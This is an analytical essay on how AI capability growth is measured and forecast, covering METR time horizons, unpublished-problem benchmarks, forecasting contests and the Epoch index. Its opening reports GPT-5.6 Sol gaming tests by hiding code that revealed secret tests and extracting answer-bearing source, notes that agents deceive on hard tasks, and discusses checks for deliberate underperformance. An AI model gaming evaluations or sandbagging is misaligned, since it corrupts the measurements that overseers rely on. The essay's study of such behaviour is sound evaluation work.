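The effect on a time horizon can be far larger, as the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic tools. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

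| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting the runs as failures may understate ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out would be fair only if cheating were unrelated to difficulty. But METR found that agents often resort to deception when a task is hard, so leaving out those runs probably removes many that would have failed. The lowest estimate, which counts the runs as failures, is therefore the most believable of the three, although METR considers none of them robust.

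METR also compared the result with the long-term trend and with the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared. Together, these suggested that the model's ability in software and research was not far beyond that of existing models, whereas a time horizon of 270 hours would have meant that it was. Evaluators can use the same check more generally by estimating what a model should score on one test from its scores on others, and looking closely at any large excess.

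A benchmark score can be higher than a model's general capability index would suggest and still be real. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics scores are an example, and its results on new problems support them. Comparing scores with the index also fails to reveal gaming if a developer has gamed most of the tests at once, because the inflated scores will then agree with each other.

### Problems that nobody has published

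A held-out test avoids several of these difficulties, because its makers keep the tasks from developers and out of training data. In June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues went further in *First Proof Second Batch*. They collected ten statements that mathematicians had proved in their own research but had not published. They also ran the AI systems themselves, so developers could not help or choose among attempts. Thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

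Four systems took part, and at least one of them solved seven of the ten problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best got six or seven basically right. One solution took a new approach that impressed the referees. A model can't copy the answer to a new problem, but it can still copy most of the method. Three systems solved another problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question, and several solutions borrowed phrasing from that paper without citing it.

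For a third batch, in October, the organisers introduced negative marks for wrong proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and that ProofCouncil, an academic system that coordinates calls to existing models, solved nine. Neither result is strong evidence about the pace of progress, because with only ten problems, a score of seven is compatible with a true success rate from 35% to 93%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, also warns against pooling the second and third batches, because the problems and the marking rules changed.

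*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its conditions, so the old answer no longer applied. One problem moved a published calculation on black holes from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper, used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, and got the wrong answer. Altered problems like this one show whether a model can adapt a method or only repeat it.

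GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web access and 46 without. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. This helps to explain how a model can do so well on work that requires little originality, but it isn't gaming, since physicists also rely on published methods. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which may have leaked a few answers to developers.

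### Scores that are too low

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong. When they checked these answers with the contributors, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. Each wrong answer in the key would have lowered the model's score by two percentage points. Such errors matter most when a benchmark is nearly saturated. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and the test can't measure progress beyond that score.

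A model can also fail because it reaches a limit on how much text it can use. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one of the physics problems with web access because it repeatedly reached its output limit, but it solved the same problem without web access. METR also checks whether a model had a large enough budget of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write.

The software around a model, which gives it tools and manages its work, has a less predictable effect. When METR moved to a new testing system, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old system and the new one. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only the drops for o3 and GPT-4o were statistically significant. More elaborate software can help a great deal on very large tasks. According to a post from Redwood Research, it might moderately improve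 results on METR's tasks, but most of the remaining failures there reflect real limits of the models.

Some models fail because they do not attempt the task. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two of the physics problems as impossible. In First Proof's third batch, a system called Siege submitted nothing for five of the ten problems. This is sensible when wrong proofs lose marks, but it makes Siege's score of three hard to compare with earlier results. Safety training can also cause refusals, especially in cybersecurity. Testers can separate refusal from inability if the developer gives them a version with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

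A model could also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it also found many cases of cheating. Reviewing transcripts can therefore reveal that a score is too low or too high when the score alone would not.

### Proofs of open problems

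A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra produced the arguments and then wrote them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Other AI systems have since solved more open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

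After a computer checks a proof, a mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. Someone also has to confirm that the problem had not already been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Such cases are not unusual. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems in the database moved from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years earlier.

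Once these points are settled, a proof is very strong evidence against the view that AI cannot do original mathematics. Publishing only the successes does not weaken this evidence much, because a system without that ability would have had no successes to publish. The proofs are far weaker evidence of how often the system succeeds, because OpenAI would have made the same announcement whether it had solved ten problems out of 12 or ten out of 1,000. OpenAI called its ten results "a selection", and Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success.

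If the list of problems is fixed in advance, a model's success rate can be calculated, such as GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) provides another fixed list of 82 unresolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics.

A random sample gives a broader picture than a list of well-known problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. A stronger version of that model then tried the unresolved ones, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried what remained. Together the models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. Each was reviewed by another copy of the model that had written it, and 84% passed, which is about 105 of the 200 conjectures, or just over half.

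The true figure could be considerably lower. A model may overlook the same error when it reviews work by a similar model, and Jenne and colleagues did not ask experts to verify the results. Some counterexamples also relied on careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture about graphs (networks of points and lines) with a single-point graph, which it labelled a "literal counterexample". Whoever posed the conjecture probably assumed that such cases didn't count. About 60% of the verified counterexamples from the first two rounds were standard examples that a specialist would have tried early on.

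Results on the random sample and the Erdős list differ so much because many recent conjectures have had little attention, whereas the Erdős problems have resisted mathematicians for a long time. A forecaster who wants to know how soon AI could do most of a mathematician's work would learn more from the random sample. The famous proofs are better evidence of how hard a problem AI can sometimes solve.

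### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting contests also protect against memorised answers, because nobody knows the outcomes when the contestants commit to their forecasts. The contests fix the questions in advance, so a developer cannot publish only its successes.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, and their lead had shown no clear downward trend over the previous year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, in the May to August 2026 contest. Contamination cannot explain this change because the questions were new each time.

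Even on a forecasting benchmark, a system can earn part of its score without any judgment of its own, because some questions have a public market price it can copy. This is one objection to the result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares AI systems with people who have an outstanding forecasting record. Good Judgment, a company that works with such forecasters, argues in *Not So Fast* that an AI system tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. The institute itself acknowledges another weakness, which is that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has had to extrapolate from them.

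Luck also affects who wins. The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI systems, has only about fifty questions a season, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that every such contest involves a lot of luck. In the spring of 2026, 173 AI systems entered another Metaculus contest, which had 297 scored questions. The winner among so many entrants was probably lucky as well as good, for the same reason that the best of ten variants scores too high. A forecaster can correct for this by checking how the winner does on the next set of questions.

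## How is the growth trend measured, and how firm is it?

METR measures the growth trend by turning each model's successes and failures into a time horizon, then fitting a line through the time horizons of successive models. Some errors in the time horizons cancel out in the fit, so the doubling time can be more reliable than the individual time horizons.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. About four people typically attempt each task, and its human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people finish in 40, 50 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up, the human time is the cube root of 40 × 50 × 90, or about 56 minutes.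 For 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had too few valid attempts and used an expert's estimate instead.

An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t.

Here *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes humans time *t*. More able models have a higher α, and the log odds of success fall by β each time the task doubles in length.

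At the 50% time horizon the odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and log₂ t = α/β. At the 80% time horizon the odds are 4 to 1, so log₂ t = (α − ln 4)/β.

GPT-5's time horizons, as tdo listed them, were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.5 times the second, a gap of 2.45 doublings. Since ln 4 is 1.39, β is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.57, and α is about 4.0. The resulting curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. It also implies a 99% time horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

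The thousand or so runs contain less information than the same number of independent runs would. If the runs were independent, the fitted curves would predict that a model's runs on a given task all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens in 83% of cases. Repeating a run usually produces the same outcome, so the precision of a time horizon depends more on the number of different tasks than on the number of runs.

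### From time horizons to a doubling time

In the second stage, METR uses ordinary regression to fit a straight line to log₂ *h* against release date for the models that were the best when they came out. The line's slope gives the doubling time. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that this line fitted much better than linear growth in hours, and also better than a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity on a definite date. It is harder to tell whether the points could be the early part of an S-shaped curve.

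Over a short period, the slope depends heavily on which model comes first. In METR's January 2026 estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. A line between those two points has a doubling time of 113 days. If the line starts two months later, with OpenAI's o3 at 121 minutes, the doubling time is 158 days. A regression through many models is less sensitive to the choice of first model than a line through two, but the January estimates included only 11 record-setting models.

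### Why the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6

METR's published doubling time has become much shorter since March 2025, but newer models account for only part of the change. The table breaks the change into steps and converts each doubling time into doublings per year, which can be added and subtracted.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Doublings per year | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
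| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | about 210 days | 1.7 | |
| 2019 to November 2025, original tasks | 196 days | 1.9 | Newer models |
| 2023 to November 2025, original tasks | 165 days | 2.2 | Later starting date |
| 2023 to November 2025, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 2.8 | New and revised tasks |
| November 2026 update, old and new tasks | about 110 days | 3.3 | Newer models and longer tasks |

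The growth rate is about one doubling per year higher in the fourth row than in the first. More than half of the increase came from changing the tasks, about a third from leaving out models released before 2023, and only about an eighth from the models released during 2025.

METR made a fairly small change to its tasks, enlarging the set from 170 to 228 and keeping most of the old ones. Yet the new set lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early figures and raising the later ones made the growth line steeper. On a line drawn from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, about four-fifths of the extra steepness comes from the lower figure for GPT-4, a model that was almost three years old when the tasks changed.

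METR's new testing software had little to do with it. On the new tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. The set of models also changed, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33, but the two sets mostly overlap for the years since 2023.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the 95% interval for the old estimate of 165 days, which ran from 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance, because the interval shows how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR had kept most of the old ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend. The interval for the new estimate is 107 to 161 days. Growth at those rates would multiply the time horizon by between 23 and about 110 over two years.

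In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty in the statistical fit that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon but has little effect on the trend. If GPT-4's time horizon is unchanged, the doubling time on a line from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 rises from about 133 days to 138.

For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's tests to much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It is hard to tell how much of this last change comes from newer models and how much from the new tasks, because the January tasks can't reliably measure a model with a time horizon above 16 hours. Newer models could account for all of it,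 since going from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to a 40-hour week in about ten months takes 2.9 doublings, or one every 3.4 months.

The 3.6-month doubling time also isn't clear evidence of a recent acceleration. At about 110 days, it is shorter than the 131 days METR had found for models since 2023, but longer than the 89 days it had found for models since 2024. Comparing doubling times means little unless they cover the same period and tasks.

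### How errors in human time affect the trend

The estimates for the newest models depend on the longest tasks, for which METR has the fewest measured human times. In the original set, 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times, compared with only 5 of 31 in the January 2026 set. Faisal reports that human times in the November set are mostly estimates too.

The added tasks made the time horizon estimates more precise for a while. The upper end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. For Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later, it was back up to 5.5 times. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. When a model passes many of the longest tasks, the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data, and small changes in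 the results change the estimate a lot.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects METR's time horizons much more than their doubling time. It redid METR's calculation to allow for failed attempts, tasks with only a few attempts, and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Allowing for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

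These results are consistent because the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If every human time is too low by a factor of 2.3, so is every time horizon, and correcting them moves the whole line up without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of 131 days the error shifts the date at which models reach any given time horizon by about five months, however far ahead the forecast goes.

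METR's human times probably contain errors in both directions. METR thinks they are too long for an expert who already knows the project, because its contractors start without any background. Leaving out failed attempts makes them too short. To the extent that these errors are proportionally the same for short and long tasks, neither affects the doubling time.

An error in task lengths that increases with the length of the task does change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose tasks of 4 minutes are timed correctly, but tasks listed at 16 hours would take a typical professional 24. The two lengths are then 8.5 doublings apart instead of 7.9, and a doubling time of 131 days becomes 122. The 50% error changes the doubling time by only 7% because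 it is spread over about eight doublings.

The same error matters far more over a short range. If tasks listed at 8 hours really take 8 and those listed at 16 really take 24, a time horizon that appears to have doubled from 8 to 16 hours has actually tripled, and growth over that stretch was almost 60% faster than it looked. The multi-year trend is therefore fairly firm, but evidence of any change of pace in the past year depends on human times that are mostly estimates.

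### Whether each doubling is an equal gain

METR's curve assumes that doubling the length of a task always makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible curve *f* that can rise at different speeds but never fall:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β f(log₂ t).

The data determine the shape of *f*, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. All the systems share the same *f* and the same β.

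The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 3-minute one. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. To check whether the bend was an accident of the sample, Nguyen and Fithian used their model to predict results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Their model was more accurate than the straight-line version on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

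The best models passed through the flat region after 2023, so METR's straight line is better evidence of steady growth in ability than of steady growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability, α, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published time horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons were. METR's simpler model goes wrong only in the conversion to human time. It gets the abilities nearly right because the flat region covers a small part of the whole range and each ability estimate draws on every task.

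The conversion could go wrong again for longer tasks. METR's January set had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and *f* may not keep the same slope beyond that. Ajeya Cotra gives a reason to expect another flat region. Debugging a single fault is hard to divide among several people, but a month of software work usually consists of smaller pieces that a team can do in parallel. If an AI system can already do each piece and keep track of the whole, a month-long project may be only slightly harder for it than a week-long one. The time horizon could then rise sharply after a small gain in ability. Cotra doubts that work divides this cleanly, because dividing a six-month project well enough might take two months.

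One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team, rather than one person working alone. The measured length of a project that a team can divide easily would then be closer to that of its hardest indivisible part. METR would have to re-time its tasks to use this scale, and the trend might have a different slope.

The time a task takes humans is also not always a good measure of its difficulty for AI. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts AI success well, apart from the flat region. When METR tried the same method on tasks about understanding videos, the two were only weakly related. A 50% time horizon means little for those tasks, because a model may be almost as likely to fail a short task as a long one.

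### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use human time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical model behind the index, which combines results from many benchmarks even though no AI system has taken all of them. The model can compare two systems directly if they took some of the same tests, or otherwise through other systems that share tests with each.

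The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α_b (C_m − D_b)]).

*C_m* is the model's capability and *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. α describes the benchmark. A high value means that its questions are all about equally hard, so scores rise quickly once models reach that level. Ho and colleagues used least squares to fit all the values at once to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

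This method is close to item-response theory, but it uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions. One drawback is that the result depends on which benchmarks are chosen and how they are divided. If someone split a benchmark in half and published the halves separately, its questions would count twice.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A one-unit gain in capability then multiplies the odds of a right answer on WinoGrande by *e*, or about 2.7. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Epoch's public index uses the same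 approach with a different scale, so its figures are well above 100. On either scale, only differences are meaningful, so a model with twice another's value is not twice as capable.

GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, and o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them. The best models gained about 0.55 units per year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about two years of progress at the average rate.

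A single index of each model's capability predicts most scores fairly well but misses some consistent differences between developers. Claude models did better than their index implied on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. When every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the data can't show whether it is slightly too hard or far too hard for them, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

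### One kind of progress, three shapes

The index has risen in a roughly straight line, whereas the time horizon has grown exponentially. These are two descriptions of the same progress if the index is proportional to the logarithm of the time horizon, apart from a constant. Ho and colleagues found that this is approximately true. They fitted the relationship to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in log time horizon:

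time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The formula gives GPT-4 about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. METR's January 2026 estimates are 3.5 minutes and 3 hours 34 minutes.

If capability rises by *g* units per year, the exponent rises by 3.69*g* per year. Adding a fixed amount to an exponent multiplies the result by a fixed factor, so the time horizon has a constant doubling time of ln 2 / (3.69*g*) years. With *g* at 0.55, the doubling time is 4.1 months, and the interval for *g* gives a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months. The agreement with METR's 4.3 months gives both estimates some support, but they aren't independent because the conversion formula comes from METR's data.

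The table starts at GPT-4's level and adds 0.55 units per year. The last column applies the index model to an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.15 and a slope of 5.

| Year | Capability | Time horizon | Score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 94% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 99.6% |

In the third year, the index gains the same 0.55 as in the first, the time horizon gains a whole day, and the benchmark score gains less than six points. Someone who saw only one column might call progress steady, explosive or nearly finished, depending on the column. Disputes over whether AI is improving "exponentially" are therefore partly about which scale to use. It is more useful to look for a change of pace, because if capability suddenly began growing twice as fast, the index line would become twice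 as steep and the time horizon's doubling time would halve.

### Has growth sped up?

Ho and colleagues looked for such a change by fitting two connected straight lines to the index and estimating from the data where they meet. The estimate was April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units per year before then and 0.69 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. The timing roughly fits METR's finding that the time horizon grew faster from 2024, and it comes a few months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

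But the method often finds accelerations that aren't there. Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which capability grew at a constant rate, with a twofold acceleration as the threshold for an alarm. It raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise in the data and the period observed. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 (1/0.38). The historical result was 1.95 times, just below the threshold.

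Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. A fourth, the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models took that test without external tools, a condition developers had not focused on in recent training. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change. The acceleration on the other three measures may also not extend to work that a computer can't check.

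The strongest claim of acceleration concerns the period since October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own models had progressed about twice as fast on the Epoch index. Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

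Time horizons allow a rough comparison with the earlier pace of growth. Before October 2025, the index was rising by 0.69 units per year, which, by the conversion formula, is a doubling time of 3.3 months. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, ten months of growth at that pace would give about 44 hours. Growth at 1.3 times the pace would give about 84 hours, and at twice the pace more than 350. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about one working week, or 40 hours, which is close to the figure for the old pace.

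This comparison can't rule out an acceleration. Astra is OpenAI's model, and Anthropic's models might have improved faster. The estimates of how long the longest tasks take humans could be wrong by a factor of two, which would be enough to hide a 1.3-fold speed-up but not a twofold one. The formula is also based on models no newer than GPT-5, and the relationship between the index and hours may have changed since then. For now, the index suggests that progress sped up after October 2025, while the time horizon is consistent with the pace of the previous eighteen months.

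## Can the data show whether growth will level off?

For most of its course, a curve that will level off looks almost the same as one that never will. Suppose the time horizon follows a logistic curve with a ceiling *K*, and *E* is the exponential that the curve resembles at the start. Its value at any moment is then

L = E / (1 + E/K).

While *E* is small compared with *K*, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves nearly coincide. The gap between them, as a fraction of *E*, is *L*/*K*, so a time horizon at 9% of its ceiling is 9% below the exponential. The curve reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling, where it is 50% below the exponential. Measured in hours, it gets steeper until that point and then begins to flatten.

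The table assumes a doubling time of four months. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of the logistic curve to the exponential for a single measurement that falls exactly on the logistic curve and is as noisy as METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6.

| The exponential has reached | Time from the inflection point | The logistic curve lies below it by | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the ceiling | 13 months before | 9% | 1.01 |
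| A quarter of the ceiling | 8 months before | 20% | 1.06 |
| Half the ceiling | 4 months before | 33% | 1.2 |
| The ceiling | 0 | 50% | 1.8 |
| Twice the ceiling | 4 months after | 67% | 4.4 |

A gap of 20% is too small to detect when the upper end of the 95% interval is twelve times the lower end. GPT-5's interval was narrower, and an error of that size would give a ratio of about 6 at the inflection point, but only 1.2 eight months earlier. A forecaster also has to estimate the exponential from earlier models, which adds error. Growth takes about 13 months to go from a tenth of the ceiling to the inflection point, so it could go from showing no apparent slowdown to visibly slowing within a year or so.

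Errors that affect only the newest models can also look like growth levelling off. METR found that its results become more sensitive to the choice of analysis as its tasks saturate. Its correction of March 2026 lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A logistic curve is also 20% below the exponential it first followed when it reaches a fifth of its ceiling. METR's revision of its tasks two months earlier had instead made the trend line steeper.

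### A turning point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that growth might already have begun to level off. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for the 15 models that had set records, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that such a fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

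A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection on 6 June implies a particular ceiling. METR's time horizons, as tdo listed them, were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A curve that passes between them is at about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, so its ceiling must be about 3.4 hours.

Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show that the same data supported a plateau about equally well, not to forecast one. *Position*, the later version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, says more bluntly in its title that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially", but its abstract keeps the modest aim and adds a call for better ways to evaluate forecasts.

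They also fitted a more elaborate model, which treats the time horizon as the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base ability comes from the size of the model and its training data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem before it answers, and is set to zero for models without that training. In the main version, each ability follows its own logistic curve over time. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth in base ability was already slowing when reasoning training was introduced and kept total ability rising.

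The table shows how far each curve was from the 15 measured time horizons. Ge and colleagues reported the mean squared error, and its square root is roughly the size of a typical miss, in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit minimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple logistic | Squared error in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two abilities, both logistic | Error in predicted task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
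| METR's exponential | Squared error in log time | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two abilities, both flexible curves | Error in predicted task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two abilities, both exponential | Error in predicted task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

### Minutes or logarithms

The simple logistic curve has the smallest error largely because it is the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to minimise the error in the table. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that their curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's. The model in the bottom row, with two exponential abilities, becomes a single exponential like METR's when γ₂ is close to zero. It is therefore at least as flexible as METR's, but its typical error is three times as large, which shows how much the fitting method matters.

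Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. If a curve is 10% too high for GPT-5, at 137 minutes, it misses by almost 14 minutes and adds 188 to the sum of squared errors. If it is 10% too high for GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, it adds 0.16. The same percentage error counts more than a thousand times as much for GPT-5, whereas the two errors would count equally if they were measured in logarithms.

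The logistic curve fits 2025 closely only by fitting earlier years poorly. To reach METR's estimates of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a ceiling of 3.4 hours, it must have started with a doubling time of two to three months. A curve that steep puts GPT-4 at less than half a minute in March 2023, instead of 4 minutes. An error of eightfold or more is very large on a logarithmic axis, but when measured in minutes it accounts for only about 3% of the curve's total squared error.

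Neither a fit in minutes nor a fit in logarithms is simply correct. Someone forecasting how many hours of work AI can do next year may reasonably give recent models more weight, and a fit in logarithms can miss a recent slowdown because six years of older models outweigh it. But METR's errors are roughly proportional to the time horizon, so a fit in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain measurements. From April to November 2025, those measurements rose in nearly equal steps of 18 to 27 minutes, but four points in a row can look like the middle of a logistic curve by chance.

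### Why the fitted ceiling is unstable

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign of slower growth, and when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

Solving the logistic formula for the ceiling shows why:

K = 1 / (1/L − 1/E).

Suppose that the exponential trend predicts a time horizon of 10 hours for a new model.

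| Measured time horizon | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 40 hours |
| 9 hours | 90 hours |
| 9.5 hours | 190 hours |
| 10 hours or more | None |

METR could not tell these measurements apart. It estimated a time horizon of about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12. The fitted ceiling becomes reliable only when the measurements are well past the inflection point, and by then growth has clearly slowed.

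The same arithmetic limits what METR's first reason can show. A logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits METR's points about as well as an exponential does, so the lack of a slowdown is evidence only against a nearby ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours is 24% of a working month. If the ceiling were exactly one working month, Astra would be 24% below the exponential, a gap nobody could have noticed. METR's preference for the exponential is reasonable, but it is based on the curve's simplicity, as it has one fewer parameter.

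### What the next models showed

The simple logistic fit was already out of date when the paper appeared. More than six weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page with an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. This was above the fit's implied ceiling of 3.4 hours, although the interval around the estimate included that value.

The result for Opus 4.6 removed most of the doubt, because the 95% interval that Cotra reports for it, 5.3 to 66 hours, lies entirely above the 3.4-hour ceiling. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.3 hours, about equal to the bottom of the interval. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was then 40 hours, more than seven times the raised ceiling.

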